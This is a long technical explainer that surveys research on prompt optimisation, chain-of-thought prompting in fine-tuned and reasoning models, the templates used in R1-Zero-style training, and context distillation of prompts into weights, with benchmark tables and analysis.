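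GRPO learns only from an attempt's score, while GEPA, a reflective prompt search, can also use the reason an attempt failed, so it can learn from fewer attempts. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from one task and counts only the attempts GEPA made before it found its best prompt. Over complete runs, GEPA used about six times fewer on average.

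GRPO beat GEPA on one of the six tasks, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, scoring 38.0 per cent to GEPA's 32.0. This may be because skill at hard mathematics is more difficult to put into a prompt than advice about a task's format and common mistakes. The size of GEPA's lead on the other tasks depends partly on how well the reinforcement learning worked. On HoVer, Agrawal and colleagues gained only 3.3 points from GRPO, whereas Ziems and colleagues gained 10.4 with the same model on a different version of the task.

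A prompt optimised for one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent, close to the 65.2 per cent it reached with prompts optimised for it. A change to Qwen's weights can't be applied to GPT-4.1 Mini.

A prompt optimised with GEPA can still help a model already trained to reason, but the gain may have little to do with reasoning. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer after the reasoning and to write exact values instead of decimals. This made some nearly matching answers match exactly and cut the average output from 1,104 to 727 tokens. The result comes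 from a single optimisation run, so another run might find a better or worse prompt.

### Updating prompts during training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO but didn't combine them. Tiwari and colleagues did, in a method they call Fast-Slow Training. The name treats the prompt as a part of the system that can change quickly and the weights as a part that changes slowly. Each cycle works like this:

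1. The program collects the next six batches of training problems.
2. GEPA tests prompts on these problems with the model's current weights, starting from the prompts of the previous cycle. GPT-5.2 proposes the changes, and GEPA returns four or eight prompts.
3. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts. Reinforcement learning compares all eight, so an attempt can earn a positive advantage because its prompt was better.
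4. After six updates to the weights, the next cycle begins with a new prompt search.

Using several prompts keeps the attempts varied. It also trains the weights to work with a range of instructions, all of which the search has recently tested on nearly the same weights.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3 8B, which already reasons at length before it answers. The tasks were CodeIO, which involves predicting the output of Python code; Polaris, a set of mathematics problems; and HoVer-hard, a difficult version of HoVer. For mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues trained their own starting model because the standard one already did too well.

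| | CodeIO | Polaris | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in steps needed to match the peak of reinforcement learning | 3.0 times | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Reduction in total attempts, including the prompt search | 51% | 16% | 51% |
| Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 46.4% | 17.3% |
| Fitted ceiling, Fast-Slow Training | 47.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

Training time doesn't fall as much as the number of steps, because each step takes longer. On CodeIO, a step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so needing a third as many steps cut the total time by only about a third. Reusing attempts from the prompt search can save more time. On HoVer-hard, it cut the time per step by about 30 per cent without reducing accuracy.

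The ceilings are extrapolations. Tiwari and colleagues fitted each run's accuracy R to the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the amount of training, R₀ is the starting accuracy, C_mid is the halfway point and B sets how steep the rise is. As C grows, R approaches A, which is the ceiling. The gaps they actually measured were smaller. On HoVer-hard, for example, the best versions scored 22.9 per cent with Fast-Slow Training and 19.7 with reinforcement learning, a gap of 3.2 points instead of 7.7. The 19.7 is also above the fitted ceiling of 17.3, so the fit does not give a strict limit.

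The advantage seems to come from updating the prompts during training, not just from having them written by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that plain reinforcement learning did not use. Optimising the prompt once before training, with GPT-5.2 proposing the changes, did not help on HoVer-hard, the fact-checking task mentioned earlier, or on CodeIO, where the score was 41.5 per cent, compared with 41.4 for reinforcement learning alone. A longer initial prompt search didn't help either.

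This appears to conflict with Ziems and colleagues, who got better average results by optimising the prompt before training. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Ziems and colleagues ran their programs about 36,000 times per training run, while Tiwari and colleagues used about 77,000 attempts on HoVer-hard and 280,000 on CodeIO. With enough training, a model may learn whatever the optimised prompt would have provided. Even in the shorter runs, optimising the prompt first raised Qwen's HoVer score by only half a point over training alone.

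### What the prompt does for the weights

On CodeIO, the untrained model scored about 23 per cent. After Fast-Slow Training, it scored 43.1 with its evolved prompt but only 25.1 without it, so most of the gain depended on keeping that prompt. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1 with the original prompt.

A prompt that supplies task-specific advice reduces the need to train that advice into the weights, so the effects of prompting and fine-tuning are not independent. The evolved CodeIO prompt, for instance, is a long list of warnings against common errors, such as inventing a number when a calculation gets long. On HoVer-hard, the prompt explains how to put exact Wikipedia titles into a search query. Reinforcement learning without such a prompt has to build these habits into the weights.

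The weights also adapt to their particular prompts. On HoVer-hard, the Fast-Slow weights scored 21.2 per cent with their own evolved prompt, but 17.9 per cent with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model. The interaction therefore depends on which fine-tuned model is used as the "weights only" case. The score was about 2.6 per cent with neither intervention and 10.6 per cent with the evolved prompt alone.

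| "Weights only" model | Score with original prompt | Interaction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow Training | 11.6 | 21.2 − 10.6 − 11.6 + 2.6 = +1.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 21.2 − 10.6 − 16.4 + 2.6 = −3.2 |

The positive figure comes from one set of weights throughout, while the negative one compares two training recipes. The test had 221 problems, too few to rule out a true value of zero for either figure. In log-odds, both interactions are clearly negative, since adding the separate effects would predict 37 or 47 per cent instead of the observed 21.2 per cent.

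Combining prompting with fine-tuning should also change the weights less. At equal accuracy, Fast-Slow Training produced up to 70 per cent less drift from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than reinforcement learning alone.

Mathematics was an exception, in that almost all the gain came from changing the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, and the drift was about the same with both methods. Tiwari and colleagues think this was because their specially trained starting model was poor at following instructions. General advice may also be less useful in mathematics than in the other tasks, which would fit with GEPA scoring lower than GRPO on the AIME. Using harder mathematics to test a model that follows instructions well could separate these explanations.

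### Learning a second task

Less drift might make it easier to train the model on something else later. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics or physics, using either reinforcement learning or Fast-Slow Training, then gave them 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, the model learned the new task about as well as one without the earlier training. The difference was smaller for the models first trained on physics, which finished at 19.9 per cent after reinforcement learning and 24.2 per cent after Fast-Slow Training.

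The mathematics result is surprising because the two methods had caused similar drift on that task, so drift alone can't explain why only one of the models could still learn.

Another experiment points the same way. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. These are the final CodeIO scores:

| Training method | CodeIO score (per cent) |
|---|---|
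| Reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| With some problems from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 20.2 |
| With a new optimised prompt at the start of each task | 34.2 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

Penalising drift did not help, but one new prompt per task recovered most of the difference. In this sequence, the prompt seems to have helped mainly by getting the model started on the new task. Something similar happened on a puzzle about finding a path through a network. Reinforcement learning made almost no progress for 250 steps because the model almost never found a correct path. With Fast-Slow Training, the prompts began to lead the model to a few correct paths after about 50 steps, and training could then reinforce those paths.

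The benefit varied with the order of tasks. When HoVer came last, reinforcement learning finished with a higher score on it than Fast-Slow Training (49.0 per cent to 45.6), but Fast-Slow Training still had the higher average over the three tasks.

### Tests by other groups

The experiments on BetterTogether, multi-module GRPO, GEPA and Fast-Slow Training come from overlapping groups. Khattab co-wrote the first three papers, and Agrawal and Zaharia co-wrote the last three. The experiments also reuse the same few tasks, especially HoVer, and nearly all the trained models have 8 billion weights or fewer. Tiwari and colleagues tested a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on HoVer-hard, where the advantage in fitted ceilings was 2.4 points, about the same as the 2.1 points for the 8-billion version in a matching run. But this was only one task, and the largest models are far bigger.

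Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also alternated GEPA with GRPO in *P^2O*. They used optimised prompts only for hard problems, meaning those the model had solved at most once in six attempts. The prompts helped the model produce correct chains, but each training update made those chains more likely in response to the question alone, so the final model needed no special prompt.

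On six sets of mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3 4B's average score to 63.0 per cent, compared with 54.8 for GRPO with the same number of training attempts per problem. Giving GRPO two more attempts per problem, to match the computation used by the prompt search, raised its average only to 54.9. The tests used plain questions, so the gain must have come from the training data the prompts helped to produce. This is good evidence that better prompts can improve the training itself, even in mathematics. However, the average was only 58.5 per cent when a different model, Kimi K2, proposed the prompts, so the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on the details of the search.

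In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to the code around a model, called a harness. This includes the prompts and how the program presents tools, reports errors and decides when to stop. They alternated between fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models with 2 or 4 billion weights on the models' own correct attempts and searching for a better harness. None of them had worked on the four earlier papers, although three had written another paper with Khattab.

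On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, combining training with harness search beat either alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points. It also beat Kim and colleagues' own version of Fast-Slow Training, whose search could change only the prompts, by 4.2 to 13.0 points. That version used a different kind of training and a different prompt search from the original, so it doesn't directly replicate Tiwari and colleagues' results. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues reported the best test score each method reached during its run.

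They did find the same advantage in switching often. Frequent small updates beat a full round of training followed by a full harness search by 5.3 points on search questions and 9.2 on mathematics. In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing with the original weights but became effective after a little training. On search questions, by contrast, harness search alone matched the best result from training alone with far fewer attempts.

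## When do chain-of-thought prompts stop helping a fine-tuned model?

A chain-of-thought prompt stops helping once a model writes sound reasoning steps without it. After that, worked examples that help other models can lower this model's accuracy, because it may copy a method that suits it less well than its own.

### The same prompts on three models

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GSM8K. Mistral AI trained Mathstral specifically for mathematics that takes several steps. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are general models, though Qwen does well on reasoning tests. Each model got the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question after eight solved problems drawn at random from the GSM8K training set. The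 scores are in per cent:

| Model | Question only | With the step-by-step phrase | With eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 |

The phrase added 14.1 points to Llama's score but only 2.3 points each to Mathstral's and Qwen's. Mathstral and Qwen had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. The phrase multiplied Llama's odds of a correct answer by 2.1, compared with 1.2 for Mathstral and 1.3 for Qwen.

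The exemplars raised Llama's score by 12.5 points and lowered Mathstral's by 10.8. Because these effects have opposite signs, no change of scale can make them equal.

One of the paper's examples shows why Llama had more to gain. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Given only the question, Mathstral worked through the steps and answered 15. Llama first answered 16, reached 15 in its working, and then returned to 16. Its steps came too late to help, as in the LaMDA experiment where the reasoning followed the answer. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference, and Llama sometimes wrote good solutions without a chain-of-thought prompt.

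This experiment does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because three different companies built the models, presumably with different training data, and all three had some fine-tuning. It also used only one benchmark, and the models are small and date from 2024.

### How a gain becomes a loss

A little algebra shows how the same exemplars can have opposite effects. Suppose that, given only a question, a model writes steps with probability s. It is right with probability p₁ when it writes steps and p₀ when it doesn't. With exemplars it always writes steps, but in a different style, and is right with probability p₁′. The change in accuracy is

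(1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀) + (p₁′ − p₁)

The first term is the benefit of writing steps more often. The second is the effect of writing them differently, which may be negative.

In an invented example, p₁ is 0.85, p₀ is 0.20, and the exemplars' style lowers accuracy with steps to 0.75. A model that already writes steps half the time gains 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.10, or about 23 points, from the prompt. A model that writes them 98 per cent of the time loses about 9 points. The exemplars lower accuracy with steps by 10 points in both cases, but the second model gains little from writing steps more often. The prompt stops helping once a model already writes steps about 85 per cent of the time.

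Fine-tuning on worked reasoning raises s, which shrinks the first term and makes the prompt redundant. This explains why the gain from the prompt shrinks towards zero, but not why it turns into a loss.

### What makes exemplars harmful?

There are three main explanations for why a chain-of-thought prompt might make a fine-tuned model perform worse. The model may imitate a style of solution in the prompt that is worse than its own. It may fail to present its answer in the required format, or reason less well while trying to. Or the extra problems in the prompt may distract it, whatever their style.

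Pushkin and colleagues ran comparisons that partly separate these. They had each model solve the GSM8K training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and used those as exemplars instead of the dataset's own. They also graded the outputs in two ways. Under the strict rule, an answer counted only if it followed four hash signs, as it does in the dataset. Under the lenient method, the model read its finished solution and stated the final number.

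The scores can be broken down into three successive changes, in percentage points:

| Model | Number of exemplars | Adding exemplars the model wrote | Replacing them with the dataset's | Switching to strict grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 1 | −2.2 | −9.4 | −11.4 |
| Mathstral | 8 | −0.5 | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 1 | +0.9 | −2.6 | −83.9 |
| Qwen | 8 | +0.8 | −3.0 | −13.5 |
| Llama | 1 | +8.5 | +2.2 | −67.4 |
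| Llama | 8 | +8.5 | +4.0 | −1.4 |

With eight exemplars, nearly all of Mathstral's drop came from showing it the dataset's solutions instead of its own. Distraction from having other problems in the prompt accounted for at most half a point. The best explanation for Mathstral's drop is therefore that it imitated a worse style of solution.

It also fits Llama, for which the dataset's solutions were better examples to copy. Llama's own solutions made better exemplars when it wrote them after "Let's think step by step". With eight of those, its accuracy was 82.0 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent with eight it wrote without the phrase.

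Under strict grading, better formatting can look like better reasoning. With one exemplar, Qwen failed to give a valid answer 96.5 per cent of the time and scored 3.0 per cent. With 16 exemplars, it scored 81.1 per cent. Lenient grading of the same solutions gave 86.9 per cent with one exemplar and 84.5 per cent with 16, so the additional exemplars had taught Qwen where to put the answer, while its mathematics got slightly worse.

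Asking for a specific answer format can also affect the reasoning itself. When the prompt with eight exemplars also described the answer format, Qwen's score under lenient grading fell from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent, while Mathstral's rose from 73.0 to 74.2 per cent, so this effect also depends on the model.

The evidence that exemplars lowered scores is weaker for Qwen than for Mathstral. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4 per cent with dataset exemplars, but their table lists 87.6 for four exemplars under lenient grading, only one point below its score with the question alone.

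Comparing exemplars doesn't completely isolate style either, because a model's own exemplars include only problems it can solve and may be longer or more detailed than the dataset's. A better experiment would keep the questions and steps the same and change only the wording and layout. Adding a prompt padded with unrelated text of equal length would then measure distraction separately.

### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

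In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that strong models give exemplars little attention. They tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models with up to 72 billion weights on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the experiment measures what exemplars add to that instruction.

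With the GSM8K grading corrected, the instruction alone did as well as or better than eight exemplars in most cases, even when Cheng and colleagues used established methods to choose the exemplars. Exemplars had appeared to help because the grading software took the last number in the output as the answer and often missed the one in the box. Exemplars led the models to finish with a plain sentence that the software could read.

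Exemplars still clearly helped weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and Llama 2 and the first Qwen with about 7 billion each. But Qwen2.5 did best without them, even with only 1.5 billion weights. The amount and kind of training therefore seem to matter at least as much as size. This also explains why Wei and colleagues found such large gains from exemplars in 2022.

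Standard exemplars might be too easy for strong models, so Cheng and colleagues also tried exemplars with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than the standard ones, but most of the time they added nothing over the instruction alone. They beat it in a few cases, for example when the largest Qwen2.5 was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH.

Cheng and colleagues then damaged the exemplars by shuffling the words or replacing half of them with "XXX". In most settings, the Qwen2.5 models lost little accuracy. The models' attention maps also showed little weight on the exemplars. Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models tend to ignore exemplars.

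The paper's own error counts make it hard to fully accept that the models ignore their exemplars. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of those questions were the same. Adding exemplars corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, so it changed the result on 14 per cent of the test. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference. Mathstral's score also fell by 10.8 points with exemplars, which couldn't have happened if it had ignored them.

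A narrower conclusion fits both papers better. The mathematical content of ordinary prompt examples adds little for strong models, but the examples' style and format can still change the output.

### Reasoning models and their developers' advice

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the reasoning model's performance, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. It gave no figures with this advice, so the size of the loss is unknown. R1's chains of thought are far longer than typical worked examples in a prompt, so copying a short example could plausibly make the model stop too early.

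In 2025, researchers at the Wharton School compared prompts with and without a request to think step by step. With the request, models without built-in reasoning improved slightly on average, but their answers varied more, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took much more time and many more tokens, so the request can increase the user's bill without improving the answer.

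When OpenAI released o1, it told users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts and warned that few-shot prompts could also hurt performance, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o1 and its immediate successors, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the output has complex requirements. It also warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results.

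For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. In a sample of OpenAI's own coding-agent tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66 per cent. OpenAI describes these figures as directional, and they concern long prompts for agents, not worked examples in mathematics.

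By the time of GPT-6, the amount of reasoning had become a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists levels of "reasoning effort" from low to max, and users can also turn reasoning off in some models. Its prompting advice covers other topics, such as when the model should ask for approval or hand work to other agents. Google took the same approach with Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons by default. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, users can lower the thinking level to get faster replies.

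Anthropic and Google are more positive about examples. According to the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, examples are among the most reliable ways to control a response's format, tone and structure, and a few good ones also improve accuracy. In July 2026, Anthropic recommended three to five examples. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends combining examples with thinking to improve accuracy.

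The companies' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because examples of the desired output differ from examples of how to reason. Anthropic was more cautious about examples of reasoning. In 2025 it told users that Claude would follow reasoning patterns shown in a prompt, but that letting it reason freely might work better. None of this guidance comes with a controlled comparison like the one Pushkin and colleagues ran, so it shows what developers recommend for their own models but is weaker evidence about how much exemplars help or hurt.

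### What the prompt still has to supply

Prompts still matter for reasoning models. Fine-tuning can teach a model to work in steps because that habit is useful for many tasks. But the input has to specify what a particular user wants today, which files the user has, and which actions need permission.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends using prompts to supply private data and other facts from outside the training set. It also presents examples in the prompt as an alternative to fine-tuning for a new task, such as sorting product reviews into positive, negative and neutral. The examples define the labels and the answer format, which a model could not know in advance however well it reasons.

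The gains from optimised prompts described earlier mostly fit this pattern, since many of those prompts explained how to search a particular source or avoid a common error. A user who stops writing "think step by step" therefore still has reason to test prompts. A bad prompt can also do more harm when a model follows instructions more closely. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it pause work early.

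A prompt may also need to change when the model's weights change. OpenAI notes that even versions of models in the same family can respond differently, and advises developers to pin the version they use and keep tests of how their prompts perform.

### When fine-tuning weakens the chain

Fine-tuning can make a chain-of-thought prompt less useful by improving the model's unprompted reasoning, as in the cases above, or by making its chains of thought worse. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on medical exam questions, questions about everyday situations, or GSM8K. Only the GSM8K training included written steps. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models for a chain of thought.

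Fine-tuning made all three models less accurate on GSM8K when they wrote a chain of thought before answering. It also lowered chain-of-thought accuracy in many of the other tests, most of all for Llama. But the same fine-tuning generally made the GPT models more accurate when they answered directly.

One of Llama's outputs shows how badly a chain of thought can deteriorate after fine-tuning. The question asked for the diagnosis of a contact-lens wearer with a painful eye and blurred vision. The original model considered his age, job and lenses before choosing an answer, although that answer did not match its reasoning. The fine-tuned model repeated, step after step, that the patient had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious.

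Training on answers alone could easily have this effect. The loss rewards the model for giving the right answer immediately, not for writing good reasoning steps, so the updates can damage its chains of thought without anything in the training data correcting them. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models are affected less because they need smaller changes to learn a new task.

They also tested whether the chains still affected the answers by cutting each chain off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its steps and asking for the answer. After training on the everyday questions or one of the medical sets, Llama more often gave the same answer as it did with the full chain, so the later steps mattered less than before. GPT-4 changed very little.

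Training can instead aim to make the chain reflect how the model reaches its answer, but this can reduce accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made chains more faithful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

These experiments used older models, mostly fine-tuned without written steps. They don't show that modern reasoning training harms chain-of-thought reasoning, and the rise in R1-Zero's scores is strong evidence that it doesn't have to. The risk is greatest when someone takes a model that reasons well and fine-tunes it on short answers to a narrow set of questions. Testing only with direct answers afterward could miss the damage entirely.

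### The prompt used during training

Reinforcement learning also depends on a prompt, usually a fixed template like R1-Zero's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how much the template matters before any reinforcement learning takes place. They gave two Qwen2.5-Math base models five sets of mathematics problems with different prompts. These are the average scores in per cent:

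| Prompt | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template, which asks for thinking before the answer | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four exemplars | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

With the same weights, the larger model solved more than a third of the problems when given the bare question and almost none with one of the templates. Both templates ask for reasoning, but they did worse than the bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question look most like the training text. If so, a "base" model's original training can include something very like fine-tuning.

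The result doesn't hold for every base model. Llama and DeepSeek models were more likely to answer the question, instead of continuing the text, when given a suitable template.

Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Qwen model with each template and with no template. Given suitable training questions, all three versions scored about 40 per cent, so training had largely removed the effect of a bad template. The choice of questions mattered more when the template suited the model poorly. With R1-Zero's template, the model scored lower after training on a narrow set of questions. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than those in the tests. Liu and colleagues concluded that training with a poor template first has to rebuild abilities that the template disrupted, whereas training with a better one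 mainly reinforces reasoning the model can already do.

The prompt used to test the original model affects estimates of how much reinforcement learning adds. Training improved the smaller model by about 32 points over its original score with R1-Zero's template, but by only about 7 points over its original score with the question alone. Most of the larger gain comes from testing the original model with a prompt that didn't suit it.

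## Can a prompt be turned into weights?

A prompt can largely be turned into weights. If a model works better with a certain prompt, further training can often make it behave the same way without the prompt. The most direct method is context distillation, which trains the unprompted model to match the prompted model's outputs.

### Training a model to match its own prompted output

Let z again be the fixed part of a prompt and q a question. Context distillation starts with two copies of one model. The teacher keeps the weights θ and reads both z and q. The student reads only q, and training adjusts its weights θ′ to minimise the average over many questions of

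KL(p_θ(· | z, q) ‖ p_θ′(· | q))

KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P × log(P / Q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. In the invented figures for the cafeteria problem, the chain-of-thought prompt gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28 to no steps, sound steps and faulty steps. The plain prompt gave 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. With the chain-of-thought prompt as P and the plain prompt as Q, the divergence is 2.19. If training reduced it to zero, the student's chance of answering 9 to the plain question would rise from 0.15 to 0.68. The student would also have a 0.28 chance of producing faulty steps, because this objective doesn't take into account whether the answer is correct. STaR does, by discarding chains that end in a wrong answer.

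Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted the effect of a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, without using up space in the context window. Training on the prompt's text would have had a different effect. For example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning on the same list doesn't make it predict 64 straight away, because the training makes such lists more probable in general without placing one in the context. Context distillation did about as well as the prompt on many of their tests, though people comparing the two models preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time.

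Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the idea to worked examples. The task was to turn English questions about a database into SQL, a query language. These are the percentages of correct queries from a model with 6.7 billion weights:

| | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| No examples, before distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
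| No examples, after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| No examples, after ordinary fine-tuning on them | 13.4 | 18.9 |

Distillation beat fine-tuning on the same examples by about 9 points. One likely reason is that the prompted teacher can answer any number of new questions, so the student has far more to learn from than four or eight queries.

In another experiment, Snell and colleagues moved the written steps into the weights too. They first taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits on a scratchpad, using 500 worked examples, and it reached 93 per cent accuracy. They then trained it on only the final answers from its scratchpad work, and its accuracy without the scratchpad rose from 0 to 95 per cent.

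Training a model to answer without writing out steps probably can't work for every problem, since Feng and colleagues proved that some long calculations can't be done in a single pass through the network. For these problems, fine-tuning can teach the model to write steps without being prompted, but the model still has to write them.

### Distillation in reasoning models

In the original method, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the answers instead. The teacher, which sees the prompt, computes probabilities for each next token in the student's answer. Training minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_θ′(· | q) ‖ p_θ(· | z, q)), which penalises the student for writing tokens to which the teacher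 assigns low probability.

For the mathematics experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 30 problems and wrote down general lessons from its solutions, such as that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Nobody checked the solutions. These notes became the prompt to distil. The scores are in per cent, on 1,000 problems:

| | Notes picked at random | Notes that scored best in a trial |
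|---|---|---|
| No notes | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Notes in the prompt | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Distilled from the teacher's answers | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Distilled on the student's answers | 79.7 | 80.9 |

The student did slightly better without the notes than the original model did with them. Ye and colleagues point out that the student was also trained on problems the original model had never seen. They also chose when to stop training by test score, which inflates the distilled models' results. The table is therefore good evidence that distillation can preserve a prompt's benefit, but weaker evidence that distillation increases it.

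Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a different prompt for each problem, containing the worked solution, and gave the student only the problem. On competition mathematics, the method matched GRPO while generating far fewer tokens, because the teacher provides feedback on every token, while GRPO gives one reward per answer.

In this version there is no single prompt to train into the weights. *OGLS-SD* (2026) explains that a student that can't see the solution can at best learn the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might have been shown. Some of the gain may not come from the solutions. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that a teacher with its reasoning mode on improved a student with the mode off, whether or not the teacher saw the solution.

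A fixed instruction is a clearer test of whether a prompt can be turned into weights. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate logic puzzles into formulas for a solver program. One instruction was to use the same name for each concept throughout. They measured the chance that four attempts at a puzzle would all succeed. Putting the instruction in the small model's own prompt lowered that chance by 2.0 points. When they put it in the prompt of a 4-billion-weight teacher and distilled the result into the small model, the small model gained 13.0 points more than it did from the same teacher without the instruction. With an 8-billion-weight teacher, the extra gain was only 3.3 points.

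A model can therefore benefit through its weights from an instruction it can't use in its input, as long as another model can follow that instruction. The 13.0-point figure is probably a little high, since this instruction was the best of five. But it also helped more than the correct formulas did when Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a different family of models.

A model distilled to work without a prompt can do worse when the prompt is put back. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. If training had fully absorbed the prompt, putting it back should have changed nothing. Distillation only controls how the model answers without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answering differently when the prompt returns. The prompt then overturned a smaller share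 of correct answers, with an average drop of 7.2 percentage points.

### A written update that replaces a phrase

Context distillation needs gradient training. In weight-space programming, a strong language model, called the editor, instead writes code that inspects and changes another model's weights directly. Skianis and Likas tested this in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, which also provided the earlier example of two gains that aren't additive on any scale.

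They gave the editor sixteen worked GSM8K solutions and access to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and asked for an update that would make the model solve such problems from the bare question. They did not mention reasoning or trigger phrases. GPT-6 Astra was the editor in three runs and Gemini 4 Argon in one. The scores are averages over the four runs, in per cent, each on 200 new problems:

| Prompt | Original weights | Updated weights |
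|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| With sixteen worked solutions | 67.4 | – |

The phrase raises the score by 18.2 points with the original weights and lowers it by 0.7 with the updated ones. The interaction is 58.4 − 59.0 − 59.1 + 40.8 = −18.9 points, so the phrase and the weight update are substitutes, and having either one removes the whole benefit of the other. The original weights reached 67.4 per cent with worked solutions in the prompt, so a limit on what the model can score doesn't explain this.

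The simplest explanation is that the phrase and the update both get the model to write out steps. After the update, 99.6 per cent of the model's outputs contained reasoning, so there were almost no direct answers left for the phrase to prevent. The worked solutions have some further effect that neither the phrase nor the update provides, and it added another 8 points.

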